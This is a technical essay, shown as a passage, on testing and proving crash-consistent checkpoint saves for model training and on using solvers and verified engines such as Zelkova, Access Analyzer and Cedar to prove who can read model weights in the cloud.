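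According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a full pretraining checkpoint was 7.7 TB, and the job saved one every 250 steps. During a large reinforcement-learning run, a checkpoint was 14.5 TB, and the job saved one every two steps. Beam's checkpoint writer runs as a separate service, so it can finish a save after the training job has crashed.

### Nine writes and 512 crash states

Suppose eight workers write one shard each, and the coordinator writes the manifest without waiting for them. When the cluster crashes, each of the nine writes may or may not have reached storage, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible states. The manifest is present in 256 of them, and only one of those has all eight shards. In the other 255, the manifest lists at least one missing shard.

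An ordering barrier makes the coordinator wait until all eight shards are in storage:

| | No manifest | Manifest and all shards | Manifest with a shard missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a barrier | 256 | 1 | 255 | 512 |
| With a barrier | 256 | 1 | 0 | 257 |

The 256 states without a manifest are harmless as long as the loader ignores any checkpoint that lacks one and uses the previous checkpoint instead.

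These counts aren't probabilities. If the coordinator usually finishes last anyway, a missing barrier could go unnoticed for a long time. Borrill (2026), in *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure*, calculates probabilities by assuming that each piece of a checkpoint persists or fails independently. If each of 4,000 pieces has a 99.99% chance of persisting, all of them persist only 67% of the time. Borrill, who works for the company Daedaelus, concludes that incomplete checkpoints are the expected outcome at scale. But with a barrier, an incomplete attempt never gets a manifest, so the job loses only that attempt. He also argues that correlated failures make the odds worse, but they would normally improve the odds, because pieces that tend to fail together also tend to succeed together.

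A barrier doesn't help a job that overwrites its previous checkpoint. PyTorch's file-system writer assumes an empty or new directory, yet its default settings permit overwriting. If new shards replace the old ones under the same names while the old manifest stays in place, 254 of the 257 states that the barrier allows contain a mixture of old and new shards, and every file listed in the manifest exists. The manifest's contents may not reveal the mixture either. ByteCheckpoint, for example, reuses the same manifest for a whole training session because the names, positions and sizes don't change between saves. The simplest repair is to give each checkpoint its own directory. Recording the step number in every shard would also let the loader detect a mixture.

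### What the barrier is made of

On a local file system, a program's writes usually go first to memory that the operating system manages. *Scalable and Accurate Application-Level Crash-Consistency Testing via Representative Testing* (Gu, Neal and colleagues, 2025) notes that applications typically don't access the storage device directly. A program that needs a file to survive a power failure calls `fsync`, which waits until the data is on the device. PyTorch's writer has a setting for this, `sync_files`, which is on by default. NVIDIA's *Asynchronous FileSystemWriter Implementation* says the setting forces files to permanent storage.

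A carefully written job syncs every shard and then the directory, because on some file systems a file's contents can survive a crash while its name does not. It then writes the manifest under a temporary name, syncs it, renames it and syncs the directory again, so that a half-written manifest never appears under the final name. These steps protect against a reboot, but if the whole machine is lost, the checkpoint survives only if there is a copy elsewhere.

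An object store such as S3 has no `fsync`, so the barrier is to wait for a success response to every shard upload, retry any that fail, and only then upload the manifest. The coordinator needs these confirmations from many machines. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, all the nodes that hold one copy of the model share the writing of its checkpoint to S3. Since S3 now makes finished writes visible immediately, a reader that finds the manifest will also find the shards.

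On ByteDance's storage, ByteCheckpoint speeds up uploads by splitting a large file into smaller ones and sending them in parallel. It then needs an extra step to join them, which it does by changing the file system's metadata. If a barrier came before this step, the manifest could list a file that doesn't exist yet.

Waiting for every process also takes time. With about 10,000 GPUs, PyTorch's ordinary barrier stalled training for about 20 seconds per save. Wan and colleagues replaced it with messages that travel through a tree of machines and moved the check into the background. Checking in the background is safe only if no other program treats the checkpoint as complete before the check finishes.

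### A reference model for checkpoints

The reference model can be a map from training steps to complete checkpoints. It also has to track saves and deletions in progress, because a crash may interrupt them:

```
durable  = {}   # step -> state, for saves reported complete
pending  = {}   # step -> state, for saves in progress
deleting = {}   # step -> state, for deletions in progress

save(step, state):  add the state to pending
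save reported done: move the state from pending to durable
delete(step):       move the state from durable to deleting
delete done:        remove the state from deleting
crash():            keep durable; keep or drop each other entry whole
load(step):         return the state, or "not found"
```

The main property is that a checkpoint reported as durable loads back bit for bit, unless someone has asked to delete it. An interrupted save or deletion may leave either the whole checkpoint or nothing that a loader would accept. The test must reject a partial checkpoint or a mixture of checkpoints.

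As with ShardStore, the test would run random sequences of these operations on both the real library and the model. One sequence might go like this:

| Operation | What the real library may return afterwards |
|---|---|
| Save step 100 and wait for the upload | Step 100 must load |
| Start saving step 200, then crash | Step 100 must load; step 200 may load or be absent |
| Start deleting step 100, then crash | Step 100 may load or be absent |

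Deletion needs the opposite order from saving. A cleanup process should delete the manifest first, wait until that deletion is durable, and then delete the shards. Otherwise, a crash can leave a manifest that lists missing shards.

The test also needs a forward progress property like ShardStore's. After a normal shutdown, every requested save should be durable or have returned an error.

Eight workers with tiny arrays are enough to try all 512 states from the example. A more realistic test would also let a crash leave a shard partly written. If each shard can be absent, partial or complete, and the manifest is either absent or complete, there are 2 × 3⁸ = 13,122 states without a barrier. A barrier reduces this to 6,562, which a computer can still check exhaustively.

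PyTorch defines its storage layer as an interface, so a team could plug in simulated storage that drops unsynced writes. That would test the planning and the order of calls but bypass PyTorch's own file-system writer. To test the writer too, the team would have to simulate the file operations beneath it. The test should also crash different parts separately, because in a design like Beam's, the checkpoint service can keep writing after the training job crashes. A newer checkpoint may then appear after the job has restarted from an older one.

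*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of storage systems for AI research, includes part of what such a test needs. In one of its workloads, all ranks load the same checkpoint and verify it with a checksum of the parameters.

### Optimizer, data-loader and resharded state

The value stored under each step has to include everything that affects the rest of training, such as the running averages of past gradients that AdamW and other common optimizers keep. Borrill points out that if a job restores the weights from one step and these averages from another, the optimizer couldn't have produced its next update from any consistent state. This doesn't establish how much the mixture harms the model, but the test only has to reject it.

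The same error can occur without storage. *Leto* (2026) describes a system that recovers a job from the state still in the surviving hardware's memory. If a failure interrupts the optimizer while it is updating that state, the memory is left with a mix of old and new values. The unprotected update took 47 milliseconds of a 12.6-second training step, so a test that stopped the job at a random moment would interrupt the update about once in 270 attempts. Leto's protected updater made each step 0.6% longer.

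For the data loader, the reference model should record which training examples the job has already used. ByteCheckpoint's loader also keeps a buffer of text it has read but not yet assembled into a batch. Collecting about 1 GB of this state used to pause training for about 8 seconds, so the loader now prepares it during the step before the checkpoint. An off-by-one error in this early preparation could make a restarted job skip or repeat a batch even though every file is intact.

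Many jobs also load a checkpoint onto a different number of GPUs, a process known as resharding. The test can't then compare the files or the contents of each GPU, because the pieces have changed. It should reassemble each tensor (an array of numbers) and check:

assemble(load(save(state, old layout), new layout)) = assemble(state)

Loading only moves numbers, so the two sides should match exactly unless the user requests a change of number format. The test should favour awkward shapes. For example, if two GPUs evenly split a table with three rows and two columns, the first GPU holds the first row and half of the second, which isn't a rectangle. ByteCheckpoint records such a shard as two rectangular pieces, and a mistake in their positions could scramble the weights.

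If the number of data-parallel workers changes, the loader has to split or merge the text buffers without losing or duplicating text. The random-number generators need a separate rule because, for example, eight saved states don't map directly onto six workers.

ByteDance checked resharding with unit tests and by comparing the training loss before and after. Comparing the loss is a useful overall check, but it could easily miss a small error in one tensor. When a 175-billion-parameter model resumed with an unchanged layout, the loss before and after matched exactly.

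### Proving the order of writes

A proof can cover every crash state without listing them. LeBlanc, Lorch and colleagues (2025), in *PoWER Never Corrupts*, put the proof obligation on the write operation itself. Before each write, the developer must prove that every state a crash could leave is acceptable. For an operation that should happen completely or not at all, this means:

for every possible crash state s: recover(s) = recover(before) or recover(s) = recover(after)

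The function `recover` interprets the stored bytes after a restart. Ordinary verification tools can handle this condition, whereas earlier methods for proving crash consistency needed special logics or extra infrastructure. The compiler removes the proof, so it doesn't slow the program down.

In the checkpoint example, the eight shard writes would be "tentative". Recovery ignores them until a manifest exists, so the developer can show that all 256 combinations are safe with one argument about where the writes go. The manifest is a "committing" write, which must follow a flush and can leave only two states, with the manifest or without it.

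LeBlanc and colleagues used the method to build CapybaraKV, a key-value store for persistent memory, which keeps its contents without power. The work took a team of experts and newcomers about a year and a half. The store has 5,531 lines of executable code and 14,255 lines of specification and proof, and it depends on another 5,244 lines that the team trusts without proof. With the tools and experience in place, a much smaller program took about nine hours to write and verify once its specification was ready.

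The proof for CapybaraKV takes 54 seconds to check on one processor thread. In single-threaded benchmarks, the store was about as fast as Viper, an unverified competitor, and faster than versions of Redis and RocksDB for persistent memory. With 16 threads, it outperformed all three. However, it took 53 seconds to start with a full 128 GiB device, compared with 7 milliseconds for RocksDB. Its developers have integrated it with a prototype of an Azure storage system.

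A checkpoint library would be harder to verify. ByteCheckpoint has about 20,000 lines of Python, and its workers must agree over a network, which PoWER's storage model doesn't cover. PoWER also doesn't support several threads writing to the same storage region at once. A team would probably benefit most from proving the correctness of a small component that accepts finished shards and commits the manifest, and testing the rest.

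The paper's analysis of checksums applies more directly to checkpoints. The 64-bit checksum that CapybaraKV uses is guaranteed to detect up to three flipped bits in data shorter than about 1 GiB, but only one in longer data. Large shards would therefore benefit from being divided into smaller blocks, each with its own checksum. Such checksums are also unreliable for telling an old version from a new one, because the two can differ in any number of bits. LeBlanc and colleagues found an error of this kind in the update algorithm of an existing file system. A manifest that has to identify the right shards should use a cryptographic hash.

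### Does a lost checkpoint matter?

One objection to all this work is that a lost checkpoint costs only recomputation. Wan and colleagues estimate the average time that a failure wastes as

save time + load time + half the checkpoint interval

With a 30-minute checkpoint interval, the 405-billion-parameter job would lose 51 + 129 + 900 seconds, or 18 minutes, which is about 2,700 GPU-hours on 8,960 GPUs. If the newest checkpoint then fails to load, the job loses another 30 minutes, or 4,480 GPU-hours. If it saved every two steps, as Beam's reinforcement learning does, it would lose only two more steps. *FailBench* treats the interval as the upper limit on lost work, which assumes that the latest checkpoint is usable.

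The objection is mostly right about the 255 states with a missing shard. A loader that can't find a file will normally stop with an error, and the job can go back one checkpoint. The objection is much weaker for a checkpoint that loads successfully but contains the wrong numbers. Training continues from those numbers and the error carries over into later checkpoints, so going back one checkpoint may not be enough.

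Published accounts describe both kinds of failure. Wan and colleagues warn that one failed worker can corrupt a whole checkpoint, so ByteCheckpoint retries uploads and logs the stage at which a worker failed. The *Laguna* report describes a faulty machine that had shown only subtle symptoms in earlier runs. Laguna's developers found hash checks important for catching such hardware. *SCOUT* (2026) describes a system that locates faulty machines during pretraining by repeating selected computations. The paper warns that silent errors can contaminate several recent checkpoints before a repeat exposes them. It is unclear how often a crash has left a production job with an unusable checkpoint.

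*SCOUT* deals with contamination by distinguishing complete checkpoints from trustworthy ones. For mixture-of-experts models, it tracks the latest checkpoint in memory, a stored candidate awaiting validation, and a verified checkpoint. After a slowdown, the job can restart from the latest checkpoint, because a slow machine isn't necessarily computing wrong values. If SCOUT suspects corruption, the job restarts from the verified one. The crash test above can't detect this kind of corruption.

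Jobs also load checkpoints mainly for evaluation and for moving to a new training stage, rather than to restart after a failure. Over six months, ByteDance counted 34,794 cases in which a job had to reshard a checkpoint. Of these, 19,844 were for evaluation, 13,080 were for moving to a new training stage, and only 1,870 were for resuming pretraining. An evaluation of a mixed checkpoint would measure a model that never existed during training.

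ByteDance keeps all its checkpoint files for traceability and moves older ones from fast to slower disks. If an old checkpoint is damaged, repeating the training might not reproduce the same weights, especially on a different number of GPUs. The reference model should therefore include the move between disks as another operation, and the test should load old checkpoints as well as the newest.

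## Can a solver prove who can read model weights?

A solver can prove that a set of cloud access policies lets only certain principals read the weights. If the policies let anyone else read them, the solver can produce an example. AWS runs such checks at very large scale. But the proof covers only what the policies permit. An intruder might still take over an approved role, change the policies, or copy the weights from a machine that has already loaded them.

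### From a policy to a formula

An AWS policy is a list of statements, in any order. Each statement allows or denies certain actions on certain resources by certain principals, sometimes only under certain conditions, such as the request coming from a particular network. A request succeeds if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does, and fails otherwise.

AWS's policy analyser, Zelkova, translates this rule into logic. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, define a formula over the principal p, the action a and the resource r:

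allowed(p, a, r) = (some allow statement matches) ∧ ¬(some deny statement matches)

Conditions add more variables, such as the IP address of the request.

The paper's example is a folder of course files. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova checks whether Y allows every request that X allows. The solver searches for a request that satisfies X ∧ ¬Y. None exists, so X implies Y. But many requests satisfy Y ∧ ¬X. For example, Y lets someone with no connection to the university read the answers, because it denies them only to students.

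Engineers can use the same comparison to check a requirement by writing it as another policy. Suppose only machines on the university's network should read the files. The engineer writes a boundary policy that allows reads from that network and all other actions from anywhere. If the real policy implies the boundary policy, no read from outside the network can succeed.

### Hard in theory, fast in practice

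Wildcards make these comparisons difficult. In a policy, `*` stands for any number of characters and `?` for exactly one, so the solver may have to compare the sets of strings that match two complicated patterns. This makes the problem PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and no known method is fast in every case.

Most real policies are much easier. Zelkova turns `weights/*` into the requirement that a name begins with `weights/`, which solvers handle quickly. For a pattern like `ab*bc`, Zelkova has to explicitly exclude the string `abc`, which begins with `ab` and ends with `bc` but doesn't match the pattern. Patterns with a `?` or more than two asterisks need a slower encoding.

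In 2018, Zelkova ran three solvers in parallel and used the first answer. One of them, an in-house extension for difficult patterns, was the fastest on only 525 of two million sampled checks, but the other two would often never have finished those. Of a million randomly chosen questions, 99% took less than 160 milliseconds. If the solvers run out of time, or if a policy uses a feature that Zelkova can't handle, it returns "unknown", which a security team should treat as a failed check.

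A policy that names no principals but accepts requests from half the internet is public in practice, so Zelkova also counts a policy as public if it allows more than a set number of IP addresses. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) report in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* that their method decides whether a policy is public in under 3 seconds for 99.999% of the policies they evaluated.

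In 2018, AWS services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. The abstract of a later talk, *Zelkova*, gives over a billion solver queries a day, but one call to Zelkova can start several solvers, so the two figures count different things. More recently, Amazon has said that a single solver, cvc5, handles about a billion calls a day, but these include other uses, such as checking text against a company's rules. Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* also gives "more than one billion" for all of AWS's solver use, including network and code checks. These figures show the scale but not how quickly policy checks have grown.

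### From yes or no to a list of readers

Zelkova returns a yes or no, so someone has to know what to ask. In December 2019, AWS launched IAM (Identity and Access Management) Access Analyzer, which instead lists who has access. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, by Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, explains how it produces the list.

One example policy has three statements. It allows requests from networks A and B, allows requests from organisation 2, and denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. Access Analyzer cannot test every possible request, since there are 10¹² possible account numbers and 2¹²⁸ possible IPv6 addresses. Instead, it treats each value named in the policy separately and groups all the others together. Here a request comes from network A, network B or some other network, and from organisation 1, organisation 2 or some other organisation.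 The policy allows five of these nine combinations.

Access Analyzer shortens the list by starting with the broadest description, "anyone", and making it more specific only when necessary. It keeps a description if the policy allows some request that fits it but fits none of its more specific versions. In this example, six queries produce three findings:

- The request comes from network A.
- The request comes from organisation 2.
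- The request comes from network B and organisation 1.

Every request the policy allows fits at least one of the three findings, so a security engineer who accepts all three can accept the whole policy. But the findings can cover requests the policy denies. The second, for example, covers requests from organisation 2 through network B.

The paper's evaluation started with 1,387 randomly chosen policies that were in use and kept the 165 with at least ten possible findings. Access Analyzer took less than 0.43 seconds per finding on every policy except one, which took 2.3 seconds.

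### A weights bucket with an extra reader

Suppose a company keeps its model weights in a bucket, S3's container for files, that belongs to AWS account 222. Training runs in account 111, and the bucket's policy lets account 111 read the weights. Account 111 has three roles, which are identities that a person or program can take on:

- TrainJob has a policy that lets it read the weights.
- Debug has a policy that lets it do anything in S3, perhaps because an engineer once needed to investigate a failed job in a hurry.
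- Logger has no S3 permissions.

No other role in either account has any S3 permissions.

When a request crosses from one account to another, both sides have to allow it. The role's own policy must permit the read, and the bucket's policy must permit either the role or its whole account. If the bucket trusts the account, that account's administrators decide which of their roles can use the access. This is called delegation. As a formula, it is:

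canRead(p) = own(p) ∧ (bucket(p) ∨ bucket(account of p)) ∧ ¬denied(p)

Here own(p) means that p's own policy allows the read, bucket(x) means that the bucket's policy allows x to read, and denied(p) means that some policy denies the request. The engineer asks the solver for a reader other than TrainJob:

p ≠ 111/TrainJob ∧ canRead(p)

| Role | Its own policy allows the read | The bucket's policy names the role | The bucket's policy trusts the account | Can read |
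|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrainJob | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Debug | Yes | No | Yes | **Yes** |
| Logger | No | No | Yes | No |

The solver returns p = 111/Debug. Neither policy looks alarming by itself, because the bucket's policy grants access to one account in the same company and Debug's policy doesn't mention the weights.

The company can fix this by adding a deny statement to the bucket's policy:

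```
allow  principal: 111   action: s3:GetObject   resource: weights/*
deny   principal: *     action: s3:GetObject   resource: weights/*
       condition: the requester is not 111/TrainJob
```

Now denied(p) is true for every principal except TrainJob. To satisfy the query, p would have to be a principal other than TrainJob that no policy denies. This is a contradiction, so the solver reports that no answer exists.

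This proof doesn't depend on any role's own policy, so it also covers roles created later. If the company had instead removed Debug's S3 permissions, the query would have had no answer that day, but the next role with broad permissions would have brought the problem back.

The engineer should also check that TrainJob can still read the weights, because a policy that denied everyone would pass the first query. AWS has used Zelkova in a similar way to check that new customers of GuardDuty, its threat-detection service, have granted the permissions the service needs. Both queries should cover every action that returns a file's contents. For instance, S3 has a separate permission for reading older versions of a file, which the deny statement above doesn't mention.

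### Why the policies have to be analysed together

Zelkova would get the wrong answer if it analyzed each policy in this example separately. The bucket's policy names account 111 but not Debug, so it doesn't seem to let Debug in, while Debug's own policy does allow the read. If the engineer then counts only principals that both policies allow, the check finds no readers and misses even TrainJob. Counting principals that either policy allows raises false alarms about roles in accounts that the bucket's policy doesn't allow.

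In *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025) use a very similar example to show that separate results can't simply be combined with "and" or "or". Their tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, runs Zelkova on the bucket's policy twice, once with the role as the principal and once with the role's account. It then combines the results as AWS's authorization engine would. It can also include other kinds of policy, such as organisation-wide limits.

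The proof applies to the real engine only if this model matches it. The team compared the two on about 1,500 tests, which covered combinations of policy types and whether each policy allowed the request, denied it or didn't mention it. The model and the engine gave the same result every time. The team also wrote a third program based on AWS's public documentation. It missed two edge cases, and AWS corrected the documentation. The tests didn't vary the wording within each policy, because the team relied on years of earlier testing of Zelkova for that. *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025) addresses the separate question of whether the engine itself is correct.

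The multi-policy tool handles about two million requests a week, answering half within 182 milliseconds and 99% within 349. An Amazon security tool uses it to list every principal with access to sensitive customer data, such as payment and health records. This is the closest published precedent for proving who can read model weights. It is fairly safe to infer that the same analysis would work for weights, because it doesn't depend on what the files contain.

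In June 2025, AWS (2025) gave customers a similar service by adding internal access findings to Access Analyzer. Whether Debug appears in the results depends on which analyser the company turns on:

| Analyser | Scope | Result for the original weights bucket |
|---|---|---|
| External access | Account 222 | Reports that account 111 has access, but names no roles |
| External access | An organisation that contains both accounts | Reports nothing, because it trusts both accounts |
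| Internal access | An organisation that contains both accounts | Lists TrainJob and Debug |

These results follow from AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*. The external analyser doesn't examine accounts outside its scope, partly to protect their owners' privacy. The second row is the most misleading, since readers could easily mistake an empty report for good news.

The internal analyser doesn't work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles. If more than 3,000 principals can access one resource, it returns an error instead of a list, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer error findings*. It analyses policies once a day, so a new reader could have access for most of a day before the analyser reported it.

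Checking a policy before it takes effect closes that gap. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) announced a check that compares a proposed policy with the current one and fails if the new version allows any additional access. In AWS's example, the check fails because the new version dropped a condition. It would also fail if someone removed the deny statement from the weights bucket's policy. In June 2024, AWS added checks for policies that grant public access or access to critical resources (AWS, 2024).

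### What the proof leaves open

With the deny statement in place, the solver has proved that the policies let only TrainJob read this copy of the weights directly. An attacker could still try to get the weights in other ways, and a policy analyser could check for some of them.

| Another way to get the weights | Further query | What the query can't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Act as TrainJob | Who may assume the role, or start a machine that uses it? | Stolen credentials |
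| Change the policies | Who may edit the bucket's policy? | Whether an authorised editor will make a bad change |
| Decrypt a stolen copy | Who may use the decryption key? | A copy of the key held outside the cloud |
| Run code where the weights are loaded | Who may open a session on the machine through the cloud's tools? | Software flaws and logins that the cloud doesn't manage |
| Read another copy | The original query, for each known copy | Copies that nobody has recorded |
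| Misuse approved access | Where may TrainJob write data? | What an approved reader intends |

The first two rows can involve several steps. If a role called Intern can assume a role called Deploy, and Deploy can assume TrainJob, then Intern can read the weights in three steps. An administrator in account 222 who can edit the bucket's policy can't read the weights today, but could remove the deny statement and grant themselves access. A single query checks only the current policies, so it would miss this change.

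A tool could start with the direct readers and add every principal that can assume one of their roles or change a relevant policy. It would repeat this step for each new entry until the list stopped growing. The final list would probably be much longer than the company expected, and it would be more useful than the original proof because it would include everyone the company has to trust.

A customer couldn't get this list from Access Analyzer alone. According to AWS's user guide, the internal analyser covers S3 buckets, DynamoDB tables and streams, and snapshots of relational databases. For roles and encryption keys, AWS offers only the external analysis, so the company would have to write its own queries to find out who inside it can assume TrainJob or use the key.

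If the company encrypts the weights with its own key, a reader needs permission both to read the file and to use the key, so the key's policy can shorten the list of readers. But someone who already has an encrypted copy needs only the key.

Machines that load the weights are harder to deal with. Even after the repair, Debug might be able to open a shell on a training machine and copy the weights from memory. AWS policies control who can do this through AWS's own tools, but they don't cover an engineer's separate login, permissions inside a cluster manager such as Kubernetes, or a malicious library that the training code imports.

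Copies of the weights are a practical problem because training leaves checkpoints in many places. Access Analyzer can list the internal readers of each S3 bucket if someone adds the bucket to the analyzer. For shared file systems and virtual disk snapshots, it reports only external access.

A query can't determine whether TrainJob is reading the weights to train a model or to steal them, but it can list the buckets that TrainJob may write to, which would reveal an obvious way to copy the weights out through S3. Other ways to copy them out depend on the network, and the risk from trusted staff needs different controls, which is one reason a policy proof can't establish a weight-security level by itself.

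### Does this problem need a solver?

*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a 2022 talk at the cloud-security conference fwd:cloudsec, argued that formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary" for access policies. The speaker, a UCLA student researcher who had worked on a simplified version of Zelkova, still recommended such tools, with some caution about their value. The speaker also objected that some customers couldn't use Zelkova before deployment and that its way of comparing policies made broad requirements hard to write.

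Some of AWS's own results support the main criticism. In the sample of 1,387 policies, 88% had fewer than ten possible findings, and Zelkova's solver for difficult patterns was rarely the fastest. In the weights example, a short script could have tested the three roles one by one and found Debug.

But simple checks can fail on policies that look harmless. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue. Both let anyone send a message if it comes from a particular source, but one adds the prefix `ForAllValues` to that condition. The condition then applies only if the request includes a source, so requests without one get through and anyone can send messages. A script that only checks whether a condition is present would treat the two policies alike.

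The script that tests roles one by one covers only the roles that exist when it runs and the conditions its author thought to try, whereas the proof for the repaired bucket covers every possible principal. An author who relied on AWS's documentation could also have made the two mistakes that Barnett and colleagues found. Because ordinary tests exposed both mistakes, this risk is more an argument for testing against the real engine than for using a solver.

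None of AWS's main papers on these tools reports how many dangerous policies a solver caught that a simpler check missed. That makes it hard to judge how much the formal guarantee adds for a typical bucket, and the talk's claim that it adds little may well be right. Model weights are a less typical case, because one missed reader could make a permanent copy.

Cost is also less of an objection than in 2022. Customers can now run checks before deployment, and AWS lists a UK price of about £0.002 per check, so 10,000 checks a month cost about £20. At that price, a company has little reason to settle for a weaker check of who can read its weights.

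The talk's warning that verification is only as strong as the specification still applies. If the company had asked only whether the original weights bucket was public, the solver would have correctly returned no, but Debug would still have had access.

### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft has long used solvers on the related problem of which machines can connect over a network. Its SecGuru tool compares network connectivity policies, according to both papers on Zelkova and Access Analyzer, but it doesn't address who may read a file. Zelkova relies on Z3, a solver from Microsoft Research.

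The AWS papers discuss earlier research on access policies but mention no equivalent of Zelkova at Microsoft or Google. This is only weak evidence that neither company has one, since the papers cover published research rather than cloud products.

A company that keeps its weights on another cloud can't reuse AWS's model, because the formula for canRead encodes AWS's own rules for delegation and denial. It would need a model of that cloud's rules and a way to test the model against the real authorization engine. The provider is in the best position to do this because outsiders can't see the engine's code. Barnett and colleagues had that kind of access, so they could match their model to the code line by line. A customer could still write a smaller model for the few kinds of policy that protect its weights, then compare the model's results with what happens when test accounts try to read a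 dummy file.

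## Can the authorization software itself be trusted?

AWS has good evidence that its two main authorization engines follow their specifications. The engine for Cedar, a newer policy language, is ordinary Rust code that AWS tests against a model with proven properties. AWS produced the engine that enforces its own access policies by proving a program correct and then compiling it to Java. Policy analysis depends on this evidence, because a proof that only one role can read the weights gives little assurance if the engine interprets the policy differently. An engine also can't protect a file if an application serves it without requesting an authorization decision.

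### A policy language designed for analysis

Cedar is an open-source language for an application's access rules, such as those of an internal tool for downloading models. The application sends each request to the Cedar engine, which answers "allow" or "deny". Rules for reading weights could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal in Team::"Pretraining",
  action == Action::"ReadWeights",
  resource in Project::"Frontier"
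);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"ReadWeights",
  resource in Project::"Frontier"
) when {
  !principal.cleared
};
```

The first rule lets the pretraining team read the project's weights. The second blocks anyone whose record doesn't mark them as cleared. Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. Cleared team members can therefore read the weights, but uncleared ones can't. Cleared people outside the team can't either, because no `permit` rule matches their request.

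If a rule causes an error during evaluation, Cedar ignores it. This is safe for a `permit` rule but dangerous for a `forbid` rule. If someone typed `principal.claered`, the second rule would fail on every request it was meant to block, and uncleared team members could read the weights. Cedar's validator catches such mistakes by checking rules against a schema, which lists each type of object and its attributes. A team should therefore refuse to deploy rules that fail validation.

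AWS also restricted the Cedar language so that the main questions about its policies are decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes with the right answer, although a solver can still be slow. By contrast, Zelkova, the analyser for AWS's older policy language, sometimes has to return "unknown".

### A small model beside the fast code

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called verification-guided development. The Cedar team writes a simple, executable model of each main component and proves properties of it. Programmers write the production code separately in Rust, and a test program sends the model and the Rust code the same random inputs and compares their outputs. AWS wrote the early models in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and later moved to Lean, a programming language and proof assistant.

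The Lean model has 1,673 lines, the proofs have 5,714, and the production code has 15,693. The proofs show, for example, that a matching `forbid` rule always takes precedence, that the order of the rules doesn't matter, and that a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error. The last of these took the most work to prove.

The team could have avoided the comparison by running the Lean code in production. But Lean compiles to C, so engineers would have had to debug generated C code, and a compiler bug could have introduced memory errors. Lean also has few experienced developers and lacks many useful libraries. Verifying the Rust code directly wasn't practical either, because the available tools couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library.

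As with ShardStore, purely random inputs would have been a poor test, because a random policy usually mentions attributes that don't exist and so tests little except the error handling. One of the test generators therefore creates a schema first, then objects that fit it, then policies and requests about those objects. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions it produced in a typical run were just "true" or "false". A newer generator cut that share to 9.7%. AWS runs each test for six hours a day, usually on millions of inputs.

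### What the proofs and tests found

While working on the proofs, the team found four bugs, all in the validator. One made the validator run forever on certain inputs, which they found while proving that it always finishes.

Random testing found 21 more bugs. Ten were found by comparing the Rust code with the model, and at least one of those was a mistake in the model. In another case, the code and the model measured the length of a string differently, because "length" can mean bytes, encoded characters or the symbols a reader sees. The team dropped the string-length feature because they decided it would confuse users. The other 11 bugs were found by testing properties of the Rust code itself, such as whether a policy stays the same after the program prints it and reads it back.

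Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed:

| Why testing missed them | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The inputs that trigger them rarely or never came up | Wrong results from `in`; an invalid decimal number accepted; the validator running forever |
| The tests didn't systematically produce malformed text | A crash in the policy parser; malformed policies accepted; unknown attributes accepted in a schema |
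| The tests never called the relevant functions | A crash when filling in a policy template; a failed conversion to another format; wrong type checks on filled-in templates |

The validator bug is also one of the four that the proofs exposed. The most worrying bug is the error in `in`, because both weights rules use `in` to decide whether a file belongs to the project, and the first also uses it to check who is on the team. Cedar's developers fixed this error before releasing Cedar as open source. It shows the main weakness of the method, since the proofs cover only the formal model, and random tests can miss a difference between that model and the production code.

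### Proving the analyser correct

Policy analysis can be wrong even when the engine is correct. The program that translates policies into formulas could contain a mistake, and the solver would then check formulas that don't match the policies. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes a set of verified Lean components for analysing Cedar policies.

An engineer could use such an analysis to check that no uncleared person can read the weights. The engineer writes a boundary policy that lets cleared principals, and no one else, do anything, then checks whether it allows every request the real rules allow. The real rules pass this check, but if someone deleted the `forbid` rule, the analysis would return a request from an uncleared team member as a counterexample.

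SymCert's central theorem is that the translation preserves the meaning of a policy. A first attempt to prove this in Dafny took about 8,000 lines for only part of the language, and the proof was fragile. Torlak's Lean version splits the theorem into two equalities:

```
interpret(translate(policy, unknowns))
    = translate(policy, interpret(unknowns))
    = evaluate(policy, actual inputs)
```

The unknowns are the request and stored objects that the solver is looking for, and `interpret` fills in the values the solver finds. For example, the condition `!principal.cleared` translates to "not c", where c is unknown. If the solver finds c = false, the formula becomes true. Filling in the value before translating also gives true, as the first equality requires. The Cedar model gives true for a person whose `cleared` attribute is false, as the second requires. Once Torlak had proved both equalities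 for the whole language, the central theorem needed only four more lines.

Cedar arranges objects in a hierarchy in which nothing can be its own ancestor. Enforcing this for every conceivable object could make the solver time out, so SymCert enforces it only for the objects that the policies can reach. In one example, the solver therefore returned a counterexample in which a category was its own ancestor. SymCert repairs such counterexamples by keeping the ancestors of the reachable objects and removing those of all other objects. Torlak proved that the repair doesn't change the policies' decisions, so every counterexample is real.

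SymCert took 663 hours of work, 505 of them on proofs. After that, writing and proving five analyses for an AWS service took one working day. Extending SymCert to three new Cedar features took a few minutes for one, four days for another and eight days for the third. A demonstration tool found possible authoring mistakes in three of eight sample applications. A typical query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve.

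The theorems assume that the solver is correct. The AWS service also runs a Rust version of the analyser instead of the verified Lean code. AWS tests the Rust version against the Lean version every day, but the production analyser, like the production engine, has not itself been verified.

### Replacing the engine behind AWS

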